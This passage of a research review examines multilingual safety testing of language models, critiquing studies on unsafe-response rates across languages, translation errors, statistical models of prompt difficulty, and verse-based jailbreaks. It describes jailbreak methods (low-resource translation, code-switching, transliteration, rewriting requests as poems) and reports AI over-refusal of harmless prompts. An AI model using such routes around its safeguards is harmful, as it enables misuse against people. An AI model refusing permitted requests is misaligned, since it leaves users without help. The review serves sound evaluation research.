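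Translation software also tends to be worst in languages with little digital text. Migone warns that the shared ordering of languages is confounded with degenerate translations, which contain something like repetition or nonsense. The ordering might therefore partly reflect translation quality. But all ten models received the same translations, so bad translation cannot as easily explain why one model does worse than another in a particular family. Migone found that these differences between models were statistically significant and persisted under every control.

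The ranking of the models is less secure. Migone calculated the conditional rate from the same answers in three ways that should all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank. For example, suppose model A answers 90 of 100 items safely in English, and model B answers only the 60 easiest safely. In Yoruba, A then fails on 6 of those 60 and on 21 of its other 30, while B fails on 12 of the 60. A has the higher failure rate if each model is scored on all the items it answered safely in English (30% against 20%), but the lower rate if both are scored on the 60 items they share (10% against 20%).

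If each model is scored only on the items it answered safely in English, A fails on 27 of 90 (30%) and B on 12 of 60 (20%), so B looks better. But on the 60 items they share, A fails on 10%, half B's rate. A's overall rate is higher because it includes 30 harder items that were left out of B's score because B had already failed them in English.

A buyer who looks only for the smallest gap between languages may choose an unsafe model. Welo Data sorted the models it tested into four groups. In the group with the smallest change, the unsafe-response rate rose by less than 6 points outside English, but these models were unsafe in every language.

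### South Asian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used prompts about South Asian life instead of a general English test set. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, and native speakers translated them into twelve languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil and Urdu. Ten models answered each prompt once in each language, and GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous.

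Their best-known result is that cross-language agreement was only 12.8%, counting a prompt as agreement only if all twelve translations receive the same label. They take this to mean that a change of language changes the safety judgement in nearly 90% of cases, but the figure doesn't show that switching from Hindi to Tamil, for example, would almost always alter the outcome. Suppose a model's answers get a prompt's usual label 84% of the time in every language, and vary at random otherwise. All twelve labels would match for $0.84^{12}$ of the prompts, or about 12%, even though language had no effect.

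The labels also overlap. The annotation guidelines allow a clear refusal to be labelled either "safe" or "refusal", so two harmless answers can count as a disagreement. The consistency scores for individual models, which are less strict, range from 58.0% for Mistral 7B to 84.8% for Grok-3. Language does seem to matter, though 12.8% is a poor guide to how much. Hindi and Marathi had more safe answers, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers.

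The models differed from each other far more. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.6%, GPT-4o mini to 20.7%, Mistral 7B to 45.5% and Qwen1.5 7B to 49.5%. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, such as a question about the capital of Kerala, so these aren't unsafe-response rates in the usual sense.

Models also failed by refusing some of those harmless prompts. They refused 4 to 9% of them overall, and Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi. Mistral gave unsafe answers too often to be considered a cautious model, so its refusals in Punjabi are very weak evidence that it had recognised any harm.

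*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports tests of two open models in English and eleven other languages. One model refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, but its refusals of innocent requests that merely sound dangerous rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. The other model instead became weaker at refusing harmful requests outside English. A single safety score for each model would have hidden this difference.

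Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, tested GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 32B in five Indian languages. Their benchmark, CompositeHarm, has 280 prompts, half of them attacks with contrived wording and half more natural requests. A translation model drafted the translations and bilingual students corrected them. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table below shows the averages for the three models in per cent, and its last column is calculated by subtraction.

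| Language | Refusal | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 4.7 | 56.0 |
| Hindi | 43.8 | 6.1 | 50.1 |
| Marathi | 40.7 | 10.4 | 48.9 |
| Assamese | 29.9 | 10.2 | 59.9 |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
| Kannada | 21.4 | 21.1 | 57.5 |

Harmful answers were more than four times as common in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. Hindi was close to English, and the models refused slightly more often in Hindi. Shukla and colleagues nevertheless describe a "complete collapse" of safety in the Indian languages. They base this on a comparison with another study's refusal rates, which were above 80% in English, French, Spanish and German, although the English refusal rate in their own study was 39.3%.

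They also argue that safety declines with a language's distance from English, but the table gives this little support. Gujarati, like its close relatives Hindi and Marathi, is distantly related to English, whereas Kannada belongs to the unrelated Dravidian family. Yet Gujarati and Kannada have nearly identical results. The amount of text available for training seems a more likely explanation, though this test can't establish it.

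About half of the answers were neither refusals nor harmful. When asked in Kannada for help with a phishing email, one model replied with facts about the Kannada language and the silk and sandalwood of Karnataka. Shukla and colleagues count such replies as a breakdown of safety outside English, but answers that were neither refusals nor harmful were as common in English as in Gujarati. They mention that the natural prompts mostly led to hallucinated or off-target replies, so those prompts may be the problem. The averages also hide large differences between models. Llama gave harmful answers more than 45% of the time in Gujarati and Kannada, while GPT-OSS rarely produced harmful text and refused over two-thirds of the harmful requests.

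### African languages

Models did badly in African languages in the 79-language study, but that study relied on machine translation and an automated grader, so tests with human labels are especially useful for these languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and people labelled the answers for harmfulness, helpfulness and comprehension. The models included some built mainly for English, some broadly multilingual and some focused on Africa. In Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, most of them refused less often and gave more harmful answers than in English.

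Model failures differed between the two languages. In Yoruba, the main problem was comprehension, and much of the apparently safe behaviour was a failure to engage with the request. Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, so a model trained on English should find it easier to understand. In Pidgin, requests involving cultural stereotypes got past the safeguards most often. A translator working from an English list of dangerous chemicals and computer crimes would probably have missed these requests.

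*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a much smaller test. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) to the same prompts in five other languages were unsafe. Rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. On the 25 prompts that gave more context, the Yoruba rate was 24%, but that is only six answers, and no Yoruba speaker has checked them.

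The paper compares its 9.3% with GPT-4's 79% and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training may explain the difference. That is possible, but the two tests used different models, prompts and counting methods, so the figures can't show a trend.

The shortage of suitable test material is starting to ease. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, a competition in 2026 collected over 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave and kept 4,216 of them for a public benchmark. A third are in Swahili, and the rest are in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan. The organisers have not published results for individual models.

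English is not always the safest language. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translated prompts succeeded against Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals, but Llama failed most often in English. Zhang and colleagues also found 22 model configurations that were less safe in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* also reports that prompts rewritten around real local groups and institutions uncovered failures that translation alone missed.

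### Mixed languages, scripts and dialects

All these tests use one language per prompt, but many bilingual people mix languages. Yoo and colleagues built an early benchmark of code-switched prompts in 2025. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites their work as evidence that models treat the same content differently when it is written in a mix of languages.

*Minionese* (2026) tests requests in 18 languages, divided into four groups by how much digital text they have. Each request appears in four forms: an ordinary translation, code-switching (a mixture of languages), a transliteration into another script, and "translationese", the stilted style of a literal translation. Each form produced a different pattern of failures. The effect of transliteration depended on the script, which fits the earlier result for Arabic in Latin letters. Code-switching continued to work in the languages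 with the least digital text.

That last result fits with GPT-4's mostly confused replies in Hmong. The model is more likely to understand a request that is partly in a language it handles well, but the unusual mixture of languages may still fall outside its safety training.

The results in *Minionese* depend on an automated judge, WildGuard, which agreed with human labels 100% of the time in a spot check of a random sample. The institutes in the joint test used a different judge and found 15% disagreement in Telugu. Checking each language separately would therefore be more reassuring.

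Mixed prompts can also confuse a model. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a model that answered in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise or produced incoherent text. The testers added a "confused" label for their judge to use.

A prompt that mixes English and Spanish can have its instructions in English and its harmful request in Spanish, or the other way round. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compares these two arrangements for English–Spanish and English–Chinese prompts. When the whole prompt was in English, the four models refused between 88.4% and 99.5% of the requests. Swapping the languages changes both which part is translated and how much text is translated, because the parts differ in length. According to the paper, a lower refusal rate does not by itself show that a model gave harmful answers. This caveat applies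 to any test that reports only refusals.

Dialects are harder to test because it isn't always clear which variety a prompt is written in. The joint test's Cantonese translators had to edit heavily because the translation software kept switching to Mandarin and simplified characters. The models' answers also mixed Cantonese and Mandarin, and their Malay answers drifted into a similar language. A careless tester could report a "Cantonese" score that partly measures behaviour in Mandarin. Cantonese also has no single standard written form, so even a perfect translation represents only one of several ways people type it.

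### Retrieved pages and deployed chatbots

A model with web access may read pages in another language even when its user writes only in English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tests the effect by giving models web pages in English or translated into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. In an audit of answers that a judge had scored as safe, closed-weight models refused 49.1% of the time after an English page and 43.2% after a translated one. For open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, the figures were 31.6% and 33.4%.

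These differences are modest, and they don't measure how often the models gave harmful answers, because the audit looked only at safe ones. Some of the safe answers had little to do with safety. After a translated page, 9.0% of the closed models' answers and 5.8% of the open models' cited difficulty with the language.

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok as ordinary users encounter them. It collected 800 answers to eight prompts in English and Persian during the Iran war in March 2026. According to Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian*, the Persian answers more often hedged or partly accepted antisemitic claims that the English answers rejected. The Persian answers were also shorter and less well sourced. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in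 English and none in Persian.

Eight prompts on closely related subjects are too few to measure safety in Persian as a whole. But refusal rates would miss the failure seen here, because none of the questions called for a refusal. Persian and English speakers both got answers, and the Persian speakers' answers were worse.

### What developers publish

Developers could answer some of these questions, since they know which filters were running. The unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports minimal differences in harmlessness between languages, but the comparison covers only seven widely spoken ones.

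Anthropic's *Multilingual support* covers rarer languages but measures ability, not safety. Depending on the model, scores are between 94.0% and 99.2% of the English score in Swahili, and between 87.0% and 98.5% in Yoruba. If the models understand harmful requests in Yoruba, as these scores suggest, poor comprehension no longer prevents harmful answers, and a safety score in Yoruba would be more informative than another one in French.

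Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety classifiers blocked, so at least some filters were running during these ability tests. This makes little difference to ability scores, but a developer that publishes safety scores by language should report them with and without the filters.

Outsiders have tested OpenAI's and Google's models in more languages, but often not the companies' strongest models. IndicSafe included GPT-4o mini, CompositeHarm included the open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, and the joint test included Gemma 2.

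### The main results side by side

| Study | Languages | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vij and colleagues | English and 9 others | 2 open-weight | Safe and relevant answers, human labels | Averages of 85.1% and 73.7% |
| Migone | English and 78 low-resource | 10 | Unsafe answers to items answered safely in English | 21.9% to 44.4% by model |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 12 South Asian | 10 | Unsafe answers to all prompts, a quarter of them harmless | 1.0% to 49.5% by model |
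| Shukla and colleagues | English and 5 Indian | 3 open-weight | Harmful answers, average of the models | 4.7% in English, 6.1% to 22.0% elsewhere |
| *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* | English and 11 others | 1 of 2 open models | Refusals of harmless prompts | 6.4% in English, 13.0% to 23.7% elsewhere |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | English and 5 others | Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe answers, machine labels | 0 of 75 in English, 35 of 375 elsewhere |

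No two rows can be compared to rank models or languages. Higher numbers are better in the first row but worse in the others. Migone's rates exclude every item a model had already got wrong in English, while IndicSafe's include questions that no model should refuse. The fifth row covers only harmless requests. CompositeHarm and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* come closest to measuring the same thing, but they use different prompts, models and judges, so the lower rates in *A Translational Note* don't show that Llama 3.1 is safer than the models in CompositeHarm.

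## Is the language, the translation or the particular request to blame?

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests in English and 11% in Bengali. The extra six points could come from weak safety training in Bengali, a few bad translations, or requests that mean something different to a Bengali reader. Each cause needs a different fix, but we can't identify the cause from the unsafe-response rate alone.

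Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of language, translation and request statistically. They sent MultiJail's 315 prompts, in English and nine other languages, to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most models at four levels of randomness in word choice and counted each combination of model and level as a separate "configuration", for a total of 61. GPT-5.2 graded each response from 1 (step-by-step harmful help) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the analysis counted 4 and 5 as safe.

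### A method from school exams

Examiners have a similar problem, because a pupil who gets 12 out of 20 may be weak at maths or may have sat a hard paper. *Item response theory* estimates the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, using the record of which pupils got which questions right. Admissions tests such as the GRE use it, according to the blog post *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right, and a more able pupil has a better chance.

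If one class sits the paper in translation, its pupils may find every question slightly harder because of the language. They may also find one question much harder, even though they know the maths, because it is about cricket, which they have never watched. Statisticians call this second problem *differential item functioning*. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists it among the major threats to the validity of AI evaluations.

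Zhang and colleagues treat models as pupils, prompts as questions and safe responses as right answers. For model $j$, prompt $i$ and language $L$,

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. A "hard" prompt here is one that models find hard to answer safely.

| Symbol | Meaning |
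|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | How safe model $j$ is in general |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much safer (or less safe, if negative) model $j$ is in language $L$ |
| $\beta_i$ | How hard prompt $i$ is in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | How much harder language $L$ makes every prompt |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | How much harder prompt $i$ becomes in language $L$, beyond $\gamma_L$ |
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply prompt $i$ separates safer models from less safe ones |

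In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero by definition, so English is the yardstick for the other nine languages.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$, $\theta = 0.92$ and $\beta = -2$. In English the bracket equals 2.92, which gives a 5% chance of an unsafe answer. If the prompt is translated into Bengali with $\delta = 0$, and $\gamma = 0.2$ for the language and $\tau = 0.6$ for the particular request, the bracket falls to 2.12 and the chance of an unsafe answer rises to 11%. Most of the increase comes from the particular request, so the developer should examine that request before starting a Bengali safety programme.

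A model can also be safer when the prompt is translated. For example, a model with $\theta = 0$ gives an unsafe answer to the English prompt 12% of the time. If $\delta = 0.5$ in Bengali, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0$, its rate of unsafe answers in Bengali is 9%.

### Keeping a hard language apart from a hard request

The model uses $\gamma$ and $\tau$ only as a sum, so more data won't separate them. For example, adding 0.5 to $\gamma$ for Swahili and subtracting 0.5 from every Swahili $\tau$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. An examiner would solve this problem by including some questions that she believes are equally hard in both versions of the paper. If the class with the translated paper does worse on those too, she can attribute the difference to the language.

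Such questions are called anchors. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues first dropped prompts that got safe answers less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, because a prompt with nearly the same result everywhere carries little information. They then compared each remaining prompt's results in English with its results in every other language, and kept the 40 prompts with the smallest average difference. The model holds the anchors' $\tau$ values very close to zero.

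For the other 275 prompts, they used a *sparsity prior*, a starting assumption that most $\tau$ values are near zero and a few are large. The model then assigns a large gap to a particular prompt only when the evidence is strong, and a shift shared by all the prompts goes into $\gamma$ instead.

When they tried a traditional way of choosing anchors, $\gamma$ and the average $\tau$ had a correlation of 0.943, so the two were almost interchangeable. With their own anchors and the sparsity prior it fell to 0.081. (An ordinary bell-shaped prior gave 0.191, so the anchors probably matter more than the prior.)

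They also tested the method on simulated data with known gaps, because a low correlation doesn't prove that the split is right. When half the prompts had gaps, with equal numbers in each direction, only 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When all the gaps went the same way, 60% were faulty, which is worse than picking anchors at random. In a simulation meant to resemble the real data, 27% were faulty, but they acknowledge that its gap sizes came from the estimates being tested. A large $\tau$ for one prompt is therefore better evidence than the exact division between $\gamma$ and many small $\tau$ values.

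The symbols' names also imply more than the method can establish. Zhang and colleagues call $\gamma$ the "global language processing difficulty", but its value for Swahili would rise in the same way if every developer had neglected Swahili in safety training.

### Models that fail most often in English

GPT models often had their highest unsafe-response rates in Swahili or Javanese, as one would expect from earlier tests. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. If each language were equally likely to be a configuration's worst, English would be the worst for about six.

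Grok's gap is large. These are its unsafe-response rates in English and the three low-resource languages that Zhang and colleagues audited, before and after they removed blocked requests and replies that showed a failure to understand the language:

| Language | All valid replies | After the removals |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
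| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The difference comes mostly from the configurations that answer without a reasoning step. Their rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning configurations.

As the table shows, incomprehension explains little. The audit found it in 4% of Grok's Javanese replies and under 2% of its replies in each of the other three languages. However, the auditing model was told to count any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so the audit would miss any stock refusal Grok gave because it did not understand a Bengali request.

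The number 22 makes the finding look broader than it is, because running one model at four levels of randomness doesn't produce four independent models. The 16 Grok configurations come from four models, and the four DeepSeek ones from a single model. In the paper's own figures, among pairs of configurations with similar overall unsafe rates, $\theta$ differed about ten times as much between models as between variants of the same model. However, when Zhang and colleagues refitted everything with one configuration per model, 6 of 16 models still did worst in English.

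That deals with the duplicated settings, but models from one developer also resemble each other. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an October 2026 audit of a safety benchmark, Stewart, Botter and colleagues point out that such models share training pipelines and "are not independent examinees". Four of the six models must be Grok models, so the safest reading of the result is a strong pattern in one developer's models, with weaker signs elsewhere. DeepSeek's overall unsafe-response rate was only about 3%, so its reversal is based on few unsafe answers.

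Grok also affects the paper's claim that English was the least safe language overall. Grok makes up about a quarter of the configurations and gave far more unsafe answers than most, so it adds about 2.5 points to the gap between English and Bengali in the pooled results.

The low $\theta$ that the method assigns to the non-reasoning Grok models does not independently confirm the reversal either. Since $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero in English, $\theta$ depends heavily on how a model behaves in English, and a model that fails there will get a low $\theta$ almost automatically. A more useful check used each of the other nine languages as the reference in turn, and English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations.

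### Could English prompts simply work better?

People wrote all 315 prompts in English, so the originals may be more natural and more pointed than the translations. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains the gaps between languages. If the models found translated prompts unfamiliar, the researchers would expect more unsafe answers outside English, but these models gave fewer. Every model received the same prompts, so the prompts can't easily explain why Grok reversed and GPT did not. Measured translation quality also explained very little of the gaps.

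The reply about unfamiliar text answers only half the objection. A translation can also make a request less harmful, so a model that would have complied with the original may have nothing harmful to help with. This would make models look safer in the other languages, as Grok did. The effect would be clearest in models that comply often, so even the difference between Grok and GPT doesn't rule it out.

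Still, translations that softened the requests are unlikely to explain most of Grok's gap. Non-reasoning Grok was 16.6 points less safe in English than in Bengali, and native speakers found noticeable faults in 11% of the translations they checked, across three languages. Even if every fault had turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, the faults wouldn't account for the whole gap unless the Bengali translations were much worse than average.

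Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, the 2023 benchmark whose items began as machine translations. Of 53 configurations, 22 did worst in English, including eight GPT configurations. This supports the reversal, but the GPT results suggest that the choice of requests affects which models reverse. Chance also had more influence here, because they took only one sample per prompt.

The researchers have no confirmed explanation for the reversal. One suggestion is that safety filters react more readily to text in low-resource languages. Few requests to Grok were openly blocked (0.8% in Bengali and 0.6% in English), so a filter would have to produce what looks like an ordinary refusal. When the researchers read 300 replies from the configurations that did worst in English, they found detailed compliance in high-resource languages and short refusals in low-resource ones.

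Short refusals could mean that the model recognised the harm, or that it refuses almost any request in Javanese. Harmless Javanese requests would help to distinguish these explanations, but MultiJail has no deliberate set of harmless counterparts. Over-refusal is plausible. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight benchmarks and found that models which did better on two sets of harmful requests tended to do worse on harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

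The reversal counts against a simple rule that safety gets worse as a language gets rarer. It is easier to reconcile with mismatched generalisation, the idea that refusals learned in English may not carry over to other languages, because a model that answers over a third of harmful English requests has fewer refusals to carry over.

### How much does bad translation explain?

Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automated quality measures. Better translations had slightly lower $\tau$, with a correlation of about −0.10. The square of this correlation is 0.01, so they estimate that translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in $\tau$.

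This is an average over a dataset in which most translations are good. Poor translations are rare, so they explain very little of the overall variation, but they matter a great deal for the prompts they affect. One native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated the 315 translations into their language, 945 in total. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. The average $\tau$ was 0.582 for the poor translations and 0.125 for the good ones.

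These are disappointing results for a dataset translated by native speakers. Deng and colleagues had a separate group of native speakers check a random sample, aiming for a pass rate above 97%. The two groups may have used different standards, and the later raters were told to choose the lower score when unsure. But some translations are plainly wrong. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming a car, and a question about selling illegal drugs to children became one about selling them medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

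Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme $\tau$ values, when about two would be expected by chance. Oddly, these errors made the models look *less* safe, although an innocent question should get an innocent answer. For example, 57% of replies to the Bengali question about warming a car were judged unsafe. The models may have guessed what the writer originally meant, or the judge may have marked harmless replies as harmful. GPT-5.2 and two other LLM judges did disagree more about the 100 prompt-and-language pairs with the largest gaps in either direction. They differed on whether a reply was safe in 17.7% of these cases, compared with 9.8% of the rest.

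The 1% figure also relies on weak measures. The automated scores correlated only weakly with the native speaker's ratings (0.289 in Bengali, 0.239 in Thai and 0.094 in Chinese), and a noisy measure tends to understate any real relationship. The native ratings also showed almost no overall relationship with $\tau$ (−0.010), which is better evidence that translation is a minor factor in those three languages. But no native speaker rated the Javanese or Swahili translations. In those two languages, 44% and 34% of the non-anchor prompts were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's overall effect, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven.

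### Requests that travel badly

Chance alone does not explain the $\tau$ values. When Zhang and colleagues split the data in half and fitted each half separately, the two sets of $\tau$ had a correlation of 0.904. Including $\tau$ also improved their predictions of held-out results. The probability that their method rated a randomly chosen safe response as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one rose from 0.887 to 0.939. But when they held out a whole family of models, a simple table of average safety rates for each prompt and language did better, at 0.863 against 0.834. These results don't identify the cause of the $\tau$ values, because a mistranslation is just as stable as a real gap in safety training.

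The largest gaps tend to involve physical harms. Among the 100 highest values of $\tau$, the average was 4.02 for theft, 2.70 for weapons and 2.17 for discrimination. Zhang and colleagues link this to an earlier finding that language models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones.

For theft, the size of the gap depends mostly on one prompt. Seven of the 15 highest values come from the question about hot-wiring a car, each in a different language, with $\tau$ between 5.03 and 8.56. Without those seven entries, the remaining eleven in the theft category average about 2.1, roughly the same as discrimination. The evidence for a gap is stronger for weapons, because none of the 16 entries in that category come from the car question.

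Mistranslation explains some of the gap on the car question, but none of the six severe errors is in Thai, where the question's $\tau$ was 7.92. Since the gap appears in seven unrelated or distantly related languages, it may have more to do with English than with any of them. Perhaps safety training taught models to refuse the English phrase very reliably, and they refuse the same request less reliably without it. This would be a clear case of surface coverage, though a single prompt can't establish it.

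Even an accurate translation can weaken a request. Native speakers reviewed 30 translations with top quality scores and extreme $\tau$ values, and judged that 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch. One was a request for an American politician's social security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries, and another was about escaping the FBI. For five of the 12, the native speaker also felt that the request came across differently, for example as less threatening or less specific. Because the sample was small, Zhang and colleagues call cultural mismatch only a plausible contributor. It would help to know how many ordinary MultiJail prompts have the same problem, since a collection written by Americans may contain many such references.

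A few prompts may not be harmful at all. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, which a model should answer helpfully. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful each of the 315 English prompts looked from its wording, and it placed 45 (14.3%) in the two most benign categories. The share of truly harmless prompts may be smaller, because the ratings reflect how the prompts look and the less benign of the two categories allows for a harmful reading. The ratings had no significant relationship with $\tau$, so ambiguous prompts probably don't explain the gaps between languages, but they do make absolute unsafe-response rates on MultiJail harder to interpret.

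### Is safety a single trait?

Giving each model one $\theta$ assumes that a model which refuses to help with theft will usually refuse to help with weapons too. This seems reasonable on MultiJail, where the strongest pattern in the responses was 7.37 times as strong as the next. Zhang and colleagues had set 3 as the minimum for using a single trait. They infer that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, which fits evidence of a refusal direction inside models.

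On XSafety the ratio was only 3.31. Using only one sample per prompt probably weakened the pattern, since the strongest pattern on MultiJail was also much weaker with one sample than with ten. XSafety also covers a wider range of tasks, and more varied tests tend to measure more than one trait.

Stewart and colleagues analysed the answers of 81 models to HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. It includes direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Giving each type its own trait predicted held-back answers better than using one trait for all of them. The traits for direct and scenario-based requests were closely but not perfectly correlated (0.785), and separating them still improved predictions slightly after the team removed the copyright items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the differences between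 models across their eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Their benchmarks also cover truthfulness and over-refusal, so a single factor had to account for a wider range of behaviour.

If Zhang and colleagues' model leaves out a second trait, the effect of that trait could end up in $\tau$ or $\delta$ and look like a difference between languages. Stewart and colleagues saw something similar when they compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. When they used one overall score for refusal, 13 HarmBench items seemed to favour one developer's models over equally safe models from the other. When they scored the three types of request separately, only one item did.

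Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in $\tau$, but two patterns shared across languages explained 53%. One affects all nine languages alike, and the other loosely separates Chinese, Arabic and Italian from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A developer could still use the largest $\tau$ values to choose which prompts to inspect, but a native speaker would need to read each one before the developer decided whether to retrain the model or correct the translation.

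## Do literary, archaic and classical forms of language weaken refusals?

Someone can rewrite a request as English verse or in the language of an old sermon, and a patient reader could still work out what the writer wanted. In the two largest tests of such rewriting, models gave unsafe answers to the rewritten requests many times more often than to the plain originals. But both tests changed more than the style, so it isn't clear how much of the increase the style caused.

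### Harmful requests in verse

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, November 2025) reported the first of these tests. The researchers, from Icaro Lab, a group linked to Sapienza University of Rome, wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian. Each contained a harmful request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulating people, or AI systems escaping human control. They sent the poems to 25 models from nine developers, and on average 62% of the answers were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems and GPT-5 nano to none.

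The 62% doesn't show how much verse contributes, because the paper has no results for the same 20 requests in prose. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), does include prose. It is mainly about how one model, Qwen3-14B, processes verse, but it starts with a small test of 20 harmful requests in the same four areas, each written in both verse and prose. The researchers labelled the answers by hand and found seven unsafe answers to the verse versions and six to the prose versions. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a sizeable effect, but if nearly a third of the prose versions succeed, a high rate in verse is weak evidence on its own that verse weakens refusals.

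The larger part of the 2025 test does have a prose baseline. Bisconti and colleagues took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons that covers twelve kinds of harm, and had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one as a poem. The average unsafe-response rate rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Prose | Verse |
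|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 8.81 | 76.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.15 | 66.73 |
| Qwen3 Max | 2.93 | 55.44 |
| Grok 4 | 16.04 | 34.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.06 | 9.69 |
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 6.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27 | 0.60 |
| All 25 models | 8.08 | 43.07 |

Across all the models, verse raised the rate about fivefold. The abstract's figure of "up to 18 times" seems to come from Qwen3 Max, whose prose rate was so low that any large rise would produce a very high ratio.

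The effect varied widely by developer, although the paper calls it universal. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 9.90% to 72.04% for DeepSeek's models, from 2.11% to 5.24% for Anthropic's and from 1.76% to 8.71% for OpenAI's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to prompts in verse.

A model may give few harmful answers to prompts in verse because it recognises the harm or because it can't follow the poem. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may look safer because they fail to decode the metaphors. The GPT-5 family fits this explanation, with harmful-answer rates in verse of 1.47% for the nano version, 3.73% for the mini version and 6.14% for the full model. OpenAI's two open-weight models don't, since the smaller one had a rate of 23.26% and the larger one 8.94%. Testing models on harmless poems would help show whether they understand verse. Bisconti and colleagues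 print one such poem, about baking, to illustrate their format, but they report no scores for harmless verse.

### How reliable are the labels?

Three open-weight judge models, including DeepSeek-R1, labelled the answers by majority vote. Five people also labelled 600 of the roughly 60,000 answers, or about 1%, although the paper's introduction mentions a 5% sample. Bisconti and colleagues report that the people and the models agreed strongly but give no figure, so readers can't estimate the judge models' error rates or compare them between verse and prose.

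Even so, judging errors are unlikely to explain most of the measured rise in unsafe answers, from 8% in prose to 43% in verse. If the true rate had stayed at 8%, the judges would have had to mark about 38% of the safe verse answers as unsafe. Sorokoletova and colleagues also ran the prose prompts and 1,200 verse versions through Qwen3-14B and had people check all the labels. The unsafe-response rate was 10.4% in prose and 46.9% in verse, close to the averages for the 25 models.

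Under the labelling rules, an answer is unsafe if it willingly engages with a harmful request, even if it contains nothing that would help a criminal. The 43% therefore does not measure the share of requests for which an attacker would have got working instructions.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse, helped to judge the answers and was one of the 25 models tested. Its own rate in verse, 67.57%, was the sixth highest, so there is no obvious sign of bias in its favour.

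### What else changes when a request becomes a poem?

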